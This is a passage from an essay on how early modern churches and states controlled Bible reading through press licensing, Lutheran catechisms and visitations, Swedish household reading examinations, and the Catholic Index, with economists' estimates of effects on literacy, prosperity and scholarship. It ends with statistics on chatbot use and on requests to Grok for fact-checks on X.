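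Money alone does not explain the fighting either. Parliament had abolished Ship Money and most of the other hated levies by the end of summer 1641, a year before the war began. That October, Irish Catholics rebelled. Almost everyone at Westminster agreed that England needed an army to defeat them, but many members did not trust Charles to command it.

The press is most likely to have made a difference here. London printers sold lurid reports of massacres in Ireland, some invented, which made any compromise with Catholics or their supposed friends at court look dangerous. In December 1641 the Commons took its case to the public by printing the Grand Remonstrance, a long list of complaints against the king's government. People far from Westminster could now follow the quarrel week by week and choose a side. No one has measured how many of them fought because of what they had read. A serious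 estimate would need to compare similar places where different numbers of pamphlets circulated.

The later history of licensing is the best available check on whether uncontrolled printing is enough to start a civil war. After licensing ended in 1695, England had fierce party conflict but no civil war. During an earlier lapse in licensing, from 1679 to 1685, pamphleteers fought over whether a Catholic could inherit the throne, and the only rising, in 1685, was over within weeks. Restoring licensing in 1643 also did not stop the war already under way. Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023) describes that war as fundamentally a story of disruptive technology, but it dates the collapse of press controls to 1643, the year Parliament brought them back. Charles's government broke down first, over money and Scotland, and press control broke down with it. The pamphlets then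 probably widened the quarrel and made it harder to settle.

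## Catechisms, inspections and schools in Lutheran lands

Lutheran rulers in Germany relied more on teaching than English rulers, who tried to control how people understood the Bible by regulating printers and marginal notes. Once the Lutheran rulers had rejected the bishops' authority, nobody was responsible for checking what parish clergy taught, or whether they could teach at all. From the late 1520s princes and town councils took over this job with the reformers' help. They introduced inspectors, set lessons, trained pastors and schools, and as a result most children had scripture explained to them before they could read it for themselves.

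### The Saxon inspections

Luther at first hoped that congregations would reform themselves. Strauss (1988), in *The Social Function of Schools in the Lutheran Reformation in Germany*, describes how the town of Leisnig, which Luther seems to have seen as a model, set aside too little money. This helped persuade him that voluntary effort would not be enough. In 1524 he urged town councils to run schools, writing that "the common man can do nothing." In November 1526 he told the Elector of Saxony to act as "guardian-general of the young" and make citizens support schools.

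The elector sent teams of officials and theologians on visitations, inspections in which they questioned clergy and parishioners. Inspecting parishes had been a bishop's duty, which a lay ruler now took over. Melanchthon wrote the *Instruction of the Visitors* (1528) for the inspectors. It set out what pastors should teach and included a lesson plan for Latin schools. It also provided for superintendents, senior pastors who supervised the others in their district and could report persistent offenders to the elector's officials.

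Luther served as an inspector himself and described what he had seen in the preface to his Small Catechism of 1529. He wrote that ordinary people, especially in the villages, knew nothing of Christian teaching, and that many pastors were almost incapable of teaching it. Baptised adults who took communion could not recite the Lord's Prayer, the Creed or the Ten Commandments. He complained that the new preaching had taught them to abuse their freedom. Luther blamed the bishops for this ignorance, and he was introducing a book meant to cure it, so he had reasons to exaggerate it. But his own followers had been preaching in Saxony for most of a decade, and the findings embarrassed them too.

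### Two catechisms

Luther published two catechisms in 1529. The Large Catechism was mainly for pastors and other educated adults. The Small Catechism was for households, and for pastors who knew little more than their parishioners. It covered the Ten Commandments, the Creed, the Lord's Prayer, baptism, confession and the Lord's Supper. Each short text had a question after it, usually "What does this mean?", and an answer to learn by heart. Europeana's *A path to literacy* treats the Small Catechism as the official start of the question-and-answer format, which Catholics also took up after some hesitation.

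Catechisms gave fixed answers to questions that Bible readers were still disputing. The Small Catechism says the Lord's Supper is the true body and blood of Christ, under the bread and wine. Luther published it several months before he and Zwingli failed to agree on this point at Marburg. A Saxon child could learn the answer without hearing that another reformer read the biblical passage differently.

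Luther told pastors to choose one wording and never change a syllable, because variations would confuse the young and uneducated. In 1578 David Chytraeus, a theology professor at Rostock, wanted the same uniformity in the duchy of Mecklenburg. In the scheme that Strauss quotes, pastors preached on the catechism every Sunday afternoon and began again whenever they reached the end. Schoolmasters said it aloud each day for pupils to repeat. Heads of household made their children and servants recite it before school, work or meals.

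### Ordinances, schools and pastors

Rulers gave these arrangements legal force through church ordinances, which regulated doctrine, worship and church administration in a town or territory. Most had a school ordinance attached. Johannes Bugenhagen, another of Luther's colleagues, wrote early examples for Braunschweig and Hamburg in 1528, and the town councils authorised them. Later ordinances appeared in the name of the ruling prince. In 1530 Luther supported forcing children to attend school. Parents had no recognised right to have their children taught privately, so those who objected to the schools could do little except ignore them.

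Melanchthon wrote in 1528 that schools should produce people able "to teach in the church and govern in the world". Teachers therefore looked for clever boys, including poor ones, and the government paid them to attend Latin schools. The best went on to elite schools and then university, and rulers thought the ministry especially suitable for boys from modest families. Over time, Lutheran pastors who had spent ten years or more in supervised study replaced the untrained men Luther had met in the villages.

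Other children were taught in German. Under the Württemberg ordinance of 1559, they learned prayers, the catechism, psalms and good conduct, with some reading and writing. Girls had a similar course but could not enter the schools that prepared boys for public office.

Older boys in the Latin schools studied the Bible, but mostly as an exercise in language. In Pomerania, a duchy on the Baltic, the rules of 1563 required the schoolmaster to explain Matthew's Gospel or one of Paul's letters grammatically and to avoid "learned interpretation". He then drilled the boys in Latin definitions of God, law, sin, grace, faith and the magistrate. Teachers also inspected pupils' notebooks for unapproved opinions. Pupils in Württemberg recited part of the catechism before going home at noon and again in the evening, and took an exam on it every Friday.

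Strauss argues that the drill was meant to teach obedience as well as knowledge, and that even grammar accustomed boys to living by rules. His evidence for the catechism is strong, because the officials who wrote the ordinances often gave "fear of God" and discipline as its purpose. The argument about grammar is more speculative. As Strauss himself shows, Lutherans took their Latin course almost unchanged from humanist scholars such as Erasmus, and the Jesuits used similar methods. Lutheran fears of disorder therefore cannot explain the method.

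### Did Luther give up on Bible reading?

In a 1984 article, *Protestantism and Literacy in Early Modern Germany*, Richard Gawthrop and Gerald Strauss challenged the usual link between Luther and mass Bible reading. They argued that Luther stopped urging everyone to read scripture after his early years. In 1520, for instance, he wished that every town had a girls' school where pupils heard the Gospel for an hour a day. After the Peasants' War of 1525, he and his colleagues turned to the catechism. On this view, ordinary Germans became Bible readers only with Pietism, a movement for personal devotion that spread through the Lutheran churches from the late seventeenth century.

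The school ordinances support much of this argument. Strauss found that by the 1530s Lutheran schools taught religion almost entirely through the catechism, and that most school plans did not mention individual Bible reading. Pupils heard scripture in church, where a pastor explained it. Responsible Lutherans thought private reading was unpredictable, and that the mid-1520s had shown how dangerous it could be.

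In the later study *Literacy Drives in Preindustrial Germany*, Gawthrop traced Germany's high literacy to campaigns in the sixteenth and eighteenth centuries. Interest lapsed between the two periods. Veit Ludwig von Seckendorff, a seventeenth-century official, reported that the bureaucratic elite considered it "indecent" to care about primary schools.

Luther's emphasis certainly changed, but his other writings make the break in 1525 look less abrupt than Gawthrop and Strauss suggest. He was already guiding readers with the prefaces and notes of 1522, and he dismissed the common man the year before the Peasants' War reached its height. He kept translating after the war and published the complete German Bible in 1534.

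Historians also disagree about what the catechism was for. Strauss thinks it made direct study of scripture "practically unnecessary". Roeber (1999), in *Official and Nonofficial Piety and Ritual in Early Lutheranism*, notes that Luther called it the "layman's Bible" and takes this to mean a guide that kept bringing literate people back to the main points of scripture. Luther may well have intended such a guide, while many schoolmasters, who had large numbers of children to examine, may have settled for recitation.

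A further objection is that ordinances record what rulers wanted in classrooms and tell us little about reading at home. A child who could read a catechism could try a New Testament or a pamphlet. Many Protestant catechisms, including an Icelandic edition of 1695, came with alphabets and tables of syllables, though according to Europeana historians still debate how far catechisms taught people to read. Strauss also found a few school plans that departed from the usual pattern, at Darmstadt in 1594 and Güstrow in 1602. Gawthrop and Strauss are therefore convincing about official teaching, but less so about what people did with their ability to read.

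### Did the teaching work?

Strauss had already reached a harsher conclusion in his book *Luther's House of Learning* (1978), that the reformers had largely failed to make ordinary people think and live as Christians. Inspectors visited Lutheran parishes throughout the sixteenth century and complained in their reports of empty pews, forgotten catechisms and villagers who consulted folk healers. In 1988 Strauss wrote more cautiously that the reports make it possible to argue that schooling changed people's habits less than its founders had expected. He added that in the seventeenth century churchmen were still begging parents to send their children to school.

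Geoffrey Parker, a historian of early modern Europe, was among those who replied that much depends on how one reads such records. Inspectors were looking for faults, so they could write at length about a drunken pastor but had little to write about a parish where everything was in order. Complaints about twenty parishes suggest a widespread problem in a district of twenty-five, but not in a district of two hundred. Judging whether the effort failed also requires a starting point. If half the adults in a village could recite the catechism in 1580, a pastor might despair of the other half, but that would still be an improvement on the villages Luther found in 1528 where hardly anyone could have done so.

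Villagers also had reasons to perform badly. Their examiner worked for the prince who taxed them, so a sullen silence might have been resentment more than ignorance. Roeber thinks many people had come to associate Lutheran pastors with this kind of "social discipline" by the end of the century.

Roeber mainly objects that inspections and catechism tests miss the parts of religion that people enjoyed. Lutherans took up hymns before they had a catechism to learn. The first collection, with eight texts, appeared in 1524, and by 1575 there were more than 200 collections, some for singing at home. Luther wrote hymns on the same subjects as the parts of his catechism, so a person who stumbled over the set answers might know much of their content by heart. Some Lutherans also told stories of portraits of Luther that wept or survived fires. The reformers had not meant to teach such beliefs, but the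 stories do suggest attachment to the new church.

Roeber was writing for Lutheran pastors and lay readers and had some sympathy with the churches he was defending. Hymnbook sales are also weak evidence about people who did not buy hymnbooks. Strauss can fairly answer that pastors and inspectors had every reason to tell their employers the programme was working, so their admissions of failure deserve weight. But the complaints alone cannot show whether knowledge rose or fell. To find out, someone would have had to ask the same questions in the same parishes over many years and record successes as well as failures, which is close to what Swedish pastors later did.

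### Sweden's household examinations

Sweden was thinly populated and had few schools, and its church law of 1686 made households responsible for teaching. *The church examination registers and the development of literacy* (Lindmark, 2022) explains that the law distinguished three skills and linked each to a book. People learned to read from an ABC book, memorised Luther's Small Catechism, and showed that they understood it by answering questions from a longer explanation. Masters were responsible for everyone in their household, including servants, though mothers and elderly relatives often did the teaching.

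The pastor then went from village to village, examined people in their homes and entered the results in a register. A typical eighteenth-century register had a line for each person and a column for each part of the catechism, which the pastor marked when that person knew it by heart. Most pastors also graded reading. In some northern parishes they used a symbol called the "bridge", marking its parts to record reading and comprehension. The register also noted births, marriages, deaths and moves, which made it useful to a government that needed taxpayers and soldiers.

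People had practical reasons to prepare for reading tests. Johansson (1985), in *Popular literacy in Scandinavia about 1600-1900*, notes that Scandinavian clergy could test reading when someone sought confirmation, communion or marriage, or wanted to move to another parish. Denmark and Norway relied more on schools but set the same minimum standard. In Sweden and Finland, pastors also examined adults at home, so the test was harder to escape after childhood.

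Johansson, a former clergyman, sampled registers from every Swedish diocese. Many of the earliest had not survived, so he grouped people in later registers by age. If seventy-year-olds read less well than thirty-year-olds in 1740, he could infer that teaching had improved since the older group were children. He found that reading spread rapidly after 1700, that women caught up with men during the eighteenth century, and that a large majority could read by the early nineteenth century. *Literacy* (Houston 2011) gives figures for Scandinavia as a whole. About a third of adults passed the church's reading tests in the mid-seventeenth century, and more than four-fifths could read set religious texts a century later.

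Few of these readers could write. The church did not test writing, and in the countryside only a small number of men learned it before the nineteenth century. Even in the early nineteenth century, parish schools that offered free reading lessons charged for writing lessons. A count of signatures would therefore have missed most of Sweden's readers. Swedes who needed a letter or petition could usually find a neighbour to write it.

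How well they read is less certain. Johansson counted even slight signs of reading ability, and people encountered the same few texts repeatedly. From the middle of the eighteenth century, Swedish critics complained that many people were merely reciting. Some historians therefore distinguish "restricted" literacy, limited to familiar religious books, from the ability to read and understand any new text. Britt Liljewall's study of autobiographies by common people found both kinds in the eighteenth century. The more advanced kind was often linked to writing and to the reader's own interests.

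Some people went further than the examination required. Johansson reports that homes in one northern county held more than 300 religious titles printed before 1800, and that about 80 percent of the inventories made there after a death included certain favourite books. Members of popular revival movements read so intensively that others called them "readers". But the campaign had no obvious political effect. Lindmark points out that near-universal reading did not bring Sweden the industry or democracy that theories of modernisation would predict, which is one reason scholars began to ask what kind of reading it was.

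### Did Bible reading make Protestants richer?

Early in the twentieth century, the German sociologist Max Weber argued that Protestant ideas about work and thrift encouraged capitalism. Becker and Woessmann, in *Was Weber Wrong?* (2009), proposed that Protestants prospered because learning to read the Bible gave them a skill they could use at work. They tested this with late nineteenth-century data on Prussian counties. Because the Reformation spread outwards from Wittenberg, they used distance from the town as their instrument, much as Rubin used distance from Mainz.

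They found that Protestantism led to both higher prosperity and better education, and that higher literacy could account for most of the difference in prosperity. The second conclusion needs more than the instrument can provide. In simplified form:

total effect on income = direct effect of Protestantism + (its effect on literacy × the effect of literacy on income)

Researchers can use distance from Wittenberg to estimate Protestantism's total effect on incomes and its effect on literacy. They cannot also use it to separate literacy's effect on incomes from Protestantism's effect through other channels. Suppose, for illustration, that Protestantism raised literacy by 10 percentage points and incomes by 5 percent. Literacy would explain the whole gain if each point of literacy raised incomes by 0.5 percent, but only a fifth of it if each point raised them by 0.1 percent. The figure for each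 point has to come from other evidence or assumptions, so Becker and Woessmann describe their results as "consistent with" their explanation.

The economist Jeremy Edwards (2016) reanalysed their data and concluded that the Prussian evidence rejects the literacy explanation when the instrument and controls are chosen appropriately. His *Appendix to "Did Protestantism Promote Prosperity via Higher Human Capital?"* stresses regional differences. Prussia acquired its territories at very different times, and a county's distance from Wittenberg also reflects its region. If the Rhineland differed from the eastern provinces for reasons unrelated to religion, using distance as the instrument would wrongly attribute some of that difference to Protestantism.

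Cantoni (2015), in *The Economic Effects of the Protestant Reformation*, looked for an effect on growth over a much longer period, using the populations of 272 cities in the Holy Roman Empire from 1300 to 1900. He found that Protestant cities grew no faster because of their religion. His estimate is precise, so it is more informative than a failure to find a pattern in noisy data. The working-paper version reports similar results with an instrumental variable.

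These findings conflict less than they appear to. Cantoni measured the growth of cities, while Becker and Woessmann compared the prosperity of counties near the end of his period. Population is a common proxy for a city's wealth before modern statistics, but people can become richer without their city growing faster. Binzel and colleagues found a strong rise in German-language schools in Protestant printing cities within two decades. They suggest that Catholic cities also gained from changes the Reformation had started, which would shrink the gap Cantoni was looking for.

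The Dutch case casts doubt on the idea that mass literacy needed Protestantism. Becker and colleagues describe research by Akçomak, Webbink and ter Weel, who found that Dutch literacy was already higher than in neighbouring regions by the mid-sixteenth century and traced this to a Catholic movement for popular piety that began at Deventer in the late fourteenth century. Occupation also complicates comparisons between Protestants and Catholics. Houston notes that Protestants were disproportionately artisans, merchants and professionals, who tended to be more literate than farmers and labourers whatever their church.

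### How many decades it took

Rulers could introduce a textbook within a few years, but building a network of schools took a generation or more, and general literacy usually took even longer. The figures below come from Strauss, Houston and Lindmark.

| Change | Starting point | Result | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luther's catechisms | 1529 | Main religious textbook in Lutheran schools by the 1530s | Within about a decade |
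| Lutheran school ordinances | 1528 | Linked school systems in most Lutheran states by the 1560s and 1570s | Three to five decades |
| Schools in Württemberg | 89 in 1520 | More than 400 by 1600 | Eight decades |
| Reading under Sweden's church law | 1686 | More than four-fifths of Scandinavian adults could read set texts by about 1750 | Six to seven decades |
| Men's ability to sign on certain Jutland estates, Denmark | About 20 percent around 1720 | About 90 percent by 1800 | Eight decades |

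The starting points make some of these efforts look more effective than they were. Württemberg was still Catholic in 1520, and about a third of Scandinavian adults could read before the Swedish law. Prussia took longer. Gawthrop puts its literacy at 85 percent in 1850, counting only people who could both read and write, compared with 52 percent in England. But that was more than three centuries after the first Lutheran ordinances, and the eighteenth-century campaigns had also contributed by then.

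Progress could also stall or reverse. On an estate near Odense, in the same Lutheran kingdom as Jutland, about 90 percent of men still could not sign their names at the end of the eighteenth century. Houston reports that the two areas drew level, with about 30 percent of men unable to sign, only around the middle of the nineteenth century, because the Odense men had improved and the Jutland men had lost some of their earlier gains.

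## Catholic control of books and Bible reading

Catholic bishops tried to repair their existing system for supervising belief, while Lutheran princes had to build a new one. The Council of Trent, a general church council that met on and off from 1545 to 1563, settled who could interpret scripture. Popes, bishops and inquisitors then argued for decades about who could read it in translation.

### What the Council of Trent decided

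The Council of Trent did not ban vernacular Bibles, though people often claim it did. Some of its members wanted a ban. In March 1546 the Spanish cardinal Pedro Pacheco tried to have such translations counted among the "abuses" of scripture. Cristoforo Madruzzo, the Prince-Bishop of Trent and the council's host, opposed him. François sets out the arguments on each side in *The Catholic Church and Vernacular Bible Reading, Before and After Trent*.

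Pacheco's adviser, the friar Alphonso de Castro, had argued in a 1534 book that untrained people who interpreted the Bible for themselves risked falling into heresy. Even scholars struggled with passages that seemed to contradict each other, so he expected ordinary readers to do worse. Madruzzo replied that the heretics were the scholars. Luther, Zwingli and Melanchthon all knew Hebrew, Greek and Latin, and he asked whether the council meant to abolish Bibles in those languages too. Madruzzo was right that the leaders were scholars, but a journeyman furrier wrote most of the peasants' Twelve Articles, so de Castro's fear had some basis.

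The council's secretary, Angelo Massarelli, told Pacheco that Spain and France would never accept vernacular Bibles, and that Germans, Italians and Poles would never accept a ban, as François recounts elsewhere. On 3 April the members voted on which versions of the Bible to declare authentic. Twenty-two wanted to endorse the Latin Vulgate without taking a position on other languages, fourteen explicitly opposed endorsing vernacular versions, and ten were willing to endorse them. The council therefore made no rule about vernacular Bibles and left the decision to local authorities.

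The decree of 8 April, available in English in the Hanover Historical Texts Project's *The Council of Trent* (1995), made the Vulgate the "authentic" text for public lectures, debates, sermons and commentary. François takes this to mean that the Vulgate's doctrine was sound. The council also wanted a corrected edition, but Pécharman notes that some people read the decree as forbidding any correction.

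The council forbade anyone to interpret scripture, on matters of faith and morals, against the meaning the church held or against the unanimous view of the Church Fathers, the early Christian writers whom the church treated as authorities. The ban covered even interpretations that the writer never meant to publish. Printers could issue religious books only with the author's name and the bishop's written approval, which had to appear at the front. Anyone caught with an unapproved book who would not name its author was treated as the author. The council made no general rule about access to scripture.

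### The Index of Forbidden Books

The University of Paris issued the first formal index, or list of banned books, in 1544, and other universities and cities soon followed. Pope Paul IV, who had once headed the Roman Inquisition (the papal court against heresy), published the first Roman Index in 1559. It condemned about 1,000 writings. More than half contained nothing against religion but were by authors who had left the Catholic faith, according to *Freedom of the Press?* (Becker, Pino and Vidal-Robert, 2023), a study of the indexes' effects.

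Paul's Index required the Inquisition's written permission to own or read a vernacular Bible. The Index caused such alarm that the Inquisition softened it by February 1559. Devout laymen could then apply to read a Catholic translation, but women, including nuns, could not.

Pius IV issued a milder Index in 1564. A committee at Trent had drafted it, which may be why people think the council banned vernacular Bibles. Internet Modern History Sourcebook's *Council of Trent* gives the Index's ten rules. The fourth allowed a bishop or inquisitor to let someone read a Catholic translation if he expected it to increase that person's faith. He had to consult the person's priest or confessor and give permission in writing. Anyone who kept a translation without permission could not receive absolution until they handed it over, and a bookseller who supplied one to a person without permission forfeited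 its price. The tenth rule provided for frequent inspections of printing houses and bookshops. Heirs also had to show inspectors any inherited books before using them.

| Year | Who made the rule | Permission needed to read a vernacular Bible |
|---|---|---|
| 1546 | Council of Trent | Left to local authorities |
| 1559 | Paul IV | The Roman Inquisition's |
| 1564 | Pius IV | A bishop's or inquisitor's |
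| 1571 | Committee for the Index | The Inquisition's |
| 1582–83 | Several Roman authorities | None available; bishops and inquisitors had to seize and burn copies |
| 1590 | Sixtus V | A special licence from the pope's government; the Inquisition suspended this Index after his death |
| 1596 | Clement VIII | Bishops and inquisitors could no longer give it |

The last change shows how divided Rome was. Clement VIII opposed a harsh ban, and on 27 March 1596 he issued an Index that repeated the rule of 1564. Eleven days later the Inquisition's leading cardinal made him suspend the Index. The final version, in May, kept the rule but added a note withdrawing the bishops' and inquisitors' power to apply it. The note also banned summaries of biblical history, because an Italian author had published one in 1586 to get round the ban on the full text.

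By the end of the century, there were too many Protestant books for censors even to skim. They copied titles into the Index from the catalogue of the Frankfurt book fair instead, according to a review in The New York Review of Books of Robin Vose's history of the Index.

### Italy, Spain, France and Germany

Rome's rules had the most effect in Italy. The last Catholic Bible in Italian appeared there in 1567. Roman officials later banned psalters, biblical verse and collections of the Sunday readings, which lay Italians had used since long before Luther.

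Spain made its own rules. The Spanish Inquisition apparently banned vernacular Bibles in 1492 to stop converted Jews from secretly teaching their children Judaism. Spain adopted the ten rules of 1564 but never treated Rome's list of banned books as binding.

France did not accept the 1564 Index, though the Paris theologians had their own restrictions. In 1525 they condemned a French New Testament translated by the scholar Jacques Lefèvre d'Étaples. Antwerp printers published the same translation with the approval of another Catholic faculty, the theologians at Louvain.

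Outside Bavaria, most of Germany did not accept the 1564 Index either. German Catholic theologians competed with Luther by correcting his translation against the Vulgate. Hieronymus Emser attacked Luther's New Testament in 1523 and published a corrected version in 1527. The English cardinal William Allen argued in Rome that Catholics living among Protestants needed Bibles they could read to answer them. Reading Religion's *Church, Censorship and Reform in the Early Modern Hapsburg Netherlands* reports that the pope's representative in Brussels also preferred the 1564 Index because it let local clergy decide. The church could withhold vernacular Bibles most easily where no rival church was offering them.

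### The pope's faulty Bible

The corrected Vulgate that the council wanted took more than forty years to produce. Sixtus V set up a press in the Vatican to print it and brought a printer from Venice to run it, according to Alexander S. Lawson Archive's *January 22*. An older Catholic account on eCatholic2000 says the pope read every page as it came off the press. The Bible appeared in 1590, in three volumes, with a papal bull that made it the only official Vulgate.

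An inquisitor in Venice promptly began removing other Latin Bibles from the bookshops. On 7 July Sixtus assured the Venetian government that the removals were premature, as the Jesuit scholar F. J. Crehan writes in an extract on Scriptural Mormonism (2020). Sixtus died in August. The following February Gregory XIV appointed a commission, including Allen and the Jesuit Robert Bellarmine, to revise the Bible. In 1592 Clement VIII published the replacement, which remained the church's standard Bible until 1979. The Museum of the Bible attributes the revision partly to typographical errors.

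Protestants enjoyed the embarrassment over Sixtus's Vulgate. The English scholar Thomas James compared the two papal editions with the Louvain theologians' Vulgate and listed the differences. Catholic defenders replied that Sixtus had probably never formally issued the bull, which might protect his authority on doctrine but does not excuse the poor proofreading of his edition.

Rome fixed its mistake within two years. It had capable scholars with older Latin Bibles to check the edition against, and the new popes had little reason to defend a dead predecessor's work. If inquisitors everywhere had done what the one in Venice tried to do, those older Bibles would have been harder to find, and the errors would have been harder to detect.

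### Seminaries, schools and catechisms

Catholic leaders also expanded education. In 1546 the Council of Trent provided for lectures on scripture in institutions that trained clergy, so that priests could preach from the Bible (Minnich, 2023, *Scripture and Traditions at the Council of Trent*). In 1563 it told dioceses to set up seminaries, colleges that prepared boys for the priesthood. The Jesuits, a religious order founded in 1540, opened a school for lay pupils at Messina in 1548 and later ran schools across Catholic Europe.

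Peter Canisius, a Dutch Jesuit who worked mainly in Germany, published a Latin catechism in 1555 in the same question-and-answer format as Luther's. He then published shorter versions for younger pupils. The Roman Catechism of 1566 was a handbook for parish priests, so it helped the priests who interpreted doctrine more than it helped lay readers.

Approved books could also be profitable. The Antwerp printer Christophe Plantin issued more than forty editions of one official prayer book, according to the University of Oregon's *Catholic Reformation*. A printer with a licence for such a book had much to lose by offending the censors.

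In practice, the Catholic and Lutheran systems had become quite similar. Both relied on trained clergy and memorised answers to guide ordinary believers. The main difference was that a Lutheran could buy a German Bible without his pastor's permission.

### Did the indexes reduce printing?

Becker, Pino and Vidal-Robert matched the authors named in the indexes to a catalogue of almost 710,000 editions printed between 1452 and 1650. For each index, they looked at cities within 500 kilometres, for three decades on either side of its publication. They then compared authors on the list with authors who were not:

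effect of an index = change for listed authors − change for other authors

Subtracting the second change removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as a slump in the book trade. The table gives the chance that a city printed a given listed author in a given decade.

| Index | Chance before the index | Estimated change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Paris, 1544 | 6.6% | −1.5 |
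| Louvain, 1546 | 6.3% | −1.3 |
| Portugal, 1547 | 0.9% | −0.3 (could be chance) |
| Venice, 1549 | 5.7% | −1.4 |
| Spain, 1551 | 0.8% | −0.2 |
| Rome, 1559 | 1.5% | −0.5 (weak evidence) |
| Antwerp, 1569 | 4.1% | −0.4 (could be chance) |
| Parma, 1580 | 2.6% | −0.6 |
| Munich, 1582 | 3.8% | −0.3 (could be chance) |

In Paris, the fall of 1.5 points from 6.6 is a 23 percent reduction, and the results for Louvain, Venice and Parma are similar. Few printers in Spain were issuing these authors anyway, probably because the Inquisition had been prosecuting people for decades. The effects were generally larger in the territory of the authority that issued the index. Authors listed for a single book mostly lost as much as those whose entire work was banned, which suggests that printers avoided everything by a listed author.

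The design is good, but the catalogue may exaggerate the fall, because a banned author printed anonymously could disappear from the count. The bishops at Trent had complained that printers left out authors' names and invented false presses. Such a reduction might also achieve little. The Paris result is one of the clearest in the study, yet France's religious wars began only eighteen years after that index.

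Becker, Pino and Vidal-Robert (2022) conclude that censorship helped to quell dissent but made the church lose creative people. They found that cities which printed more banned books attracted more famous people in the next decade, though printing twice as many was associated with only about 3 percent more famous newcomers. They treat printing these books as defiance, but a printer who published Luther in a Protestant city was doing what the authorities wanted. The link was strongest for religious books, so the result may partly reflect the appeal of Protestant cities.

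### Italy's scholars

*Catholic Censorship and the Demise of Knowledge Production in Early Modern Italy* (Blasutto and de la Croix, 2023) gives the largest estimate of the harm from censorship. It uses data on nearly 3,000 published scholars from Italian universities and academies and counts the editions of their work in modern library catalogues.

| Period | Median publications per scholar, Italy | Median, all Europe | Italian scholars the church censored |
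|---|---|---|---|
| 1400–69 | 72 | 27 | 7% |
| 1470–1539 | 93 | 53 | 11% |
| 1540–1609 | 73 | 61 | 8% |
| 1610–79 | 40 | 59 | 7% |
| 1680–1749 | 27 | 51 | 5% |

Few scholars were on the Index, but those who were had unusual prominence. In the group from 1470 to 1539, the typical censored scholar had about thirteen times as many publications as the typical scholar overall. By the last period, the ratio had fallen to about six. Blasutto and de la Croix think talented people increasingly chose safer subjects. Michelangelo Ricci, for example, gave up mathematics for church law.

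They built a model to estimate what would have happened without censorship. Each generation learns from the books it can buy, and printers choose between books that comply with church teaching and "revolutionary" ones. If *m* is the revolutionary share and β is the fraction of those books that censors remove, their equations reduce to a simple rule for the next generation's share, *m*′:

*m*′ ÷ (1 − *m*′) = (1 − β) × [*m* ÷ (1 − *m*)]²

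They estimate β at 18 percent and the starting share at 52 percent. Applying the rule three times gives shares of 49, 43 and 32 percent, and the last is close to the 29 percent they report for 1680–1750. Without censorship, the rule gives 54, 58 and 65 percent. In their full results, the average logarithm of publications per scholar would have been 43 percent higher without censorship, which is not the same as 43 percent more publications.

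The result depends heavily on Italy's revolutionary share having started just above half, because the formula magnifies small differences. If the share had started just below half, it would have shrunk even without a censor.

Italy had other troubles, including war, plague, restrictive guilds and the shift of trade to the Atlantic. Blasutto and de la Croix calculate that if income per person had not fallen by about 20 percent, their measure would have been 12 percent higher. But they account for these troubles only through their effect on how many books people could afford, which leaves out the scholars whom plague killed or war drove away. The sharpest fall in the table came in the period that included the great plague of 1630. The comparison of 43 with 12 therefore probably overstates how much of the decline censorship caused.

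*Science under Inquisition* estimates that the Roman Inquisition reduced Italian scientific scholarship by about 24 percent. In a paper for the American Economic Association's 2025 session *Human Capital and Religion in Historical Perspective*, Matias Cabello found that Catholic and Protestant cities had similar trends in scientists per head until the Catholic authorities tightened intellectual control. Some historians regard such claims as an echo of old anti-Catholic propaganda. Cabello tries to refute this view in *The Counter-Reformation, Science, and Long-Term Growth*. The similar earlier trends make censorship a more plausible cause of the later divergence, but they do not rule out a plague or a war that struck Catholic cities harder afterwards.

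### What control preserved

Italy and Spain stayed Catholic and avoided religious civil wars like France's. The Index was only part of the reason. Inquisitors could also arrest people, and no major Italian or Spanish ruler adopted Protestantism and protected its preachers. Catholicism also survived in much of Germany, where Catholics could read the Bible in their own language.

Church censorship probably harmed Italian scholarship, though nobody has convincingly separated its effects from those of the country's other misfortunes. The harm to ordinary Italian readers is much easier to establish. In 1500 a literate shopkeeper in Florence could follow the Sunday Gospel in an Italian book, and by 1600 the church had banned that book.

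## What people ask AI systems, and how often the answers are wrong

In the early modern period, people who wanted scripture explained outside church depended on printers, bookshops and schools, so churches and governments tried to control them. Today anyone with a phone can ask a chatbot. OpenAI's ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users by early December 2026, up from 900 million in February, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, which cites Bloomberg. Its main rival, the Gemini app, passed a billion monthly users in August (Google's *More than 1 billion people are using the Gemini app every month* (2026)). The two figures overlap because many people use both.

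### What people ask about

OpenAI sorted ChatGPT messages by purpose and classed 49 percent as "Asking", meaning requests for information or advice, rather than getting a task done or expressing something. *How People Use ChatGPT*, a 2025 study by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, found that practical guidance, seeking information and writing made up nearly 80 percent of conversations. United Nations University, summarising the study, puts practical guidance at about 29 percent and reports that seeking information grew from 14 to 24 percent.

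OpenAI's Adam Fry says ChatGPT now receives about a fifth as many search-like queries as Google (Schwartz, 2026, *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume*). But Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* notes that the company did not explain how it made the comparison.

About half of American adults use chatbots, and 42 percent of those users, or about a fifth of all adults, search for information with them, according to a Pew survey cited in McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* reports surveys in which 10 to 15 percent of Americans used chatbots to learn about elections.

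These figures cannot show how often people ask about an illness, a contract or a Bible verse, the kinds of questions they once took to a doctor, a lawyer or a priest. The ChatGPT study's main categories describe the kind of help people wanted rather than the subject, so "practical guidance" includes both workout plans and school tutoring. A question about choosing a health plan counts as seeking information, and a question about Paul's letter to the Romans could count as either.

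### Whom the chatbot replaces

Even an exact count of medical questions would not show how many patients had stopped seeing a doctor. Some people ask a chatbot instead of making an appointment, but others ask to prepare for one, or because they cannot afford a doctor.

Users of the social network X put questions in public to Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. X also has Community Notes, which volunteers write to correct misleading posts. Indicator describes a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, who projected what participation in Community Notes would have been if X had never introduced Grok. In the three months after Grok's launch, the numbers of requests for notes, contributors, notes written and ratings were all lower than projected. Some users had apparently replaced the volunteers with the chatbot.

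Most people who asked Grok, however, had no volunteer's note they could have read instead. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, collected 47,899 requests to Grok from January and February 2026 and checked whether the posts also had notes. Of the 29,294 posts in their final sample, 84.4 percent had no note, and only 3.3 percent had one that ordinary readers could see. *Asking Grok* (2026) similarly found that only 11.2 percent of the posts people asked Grok about had received even a request for a note.

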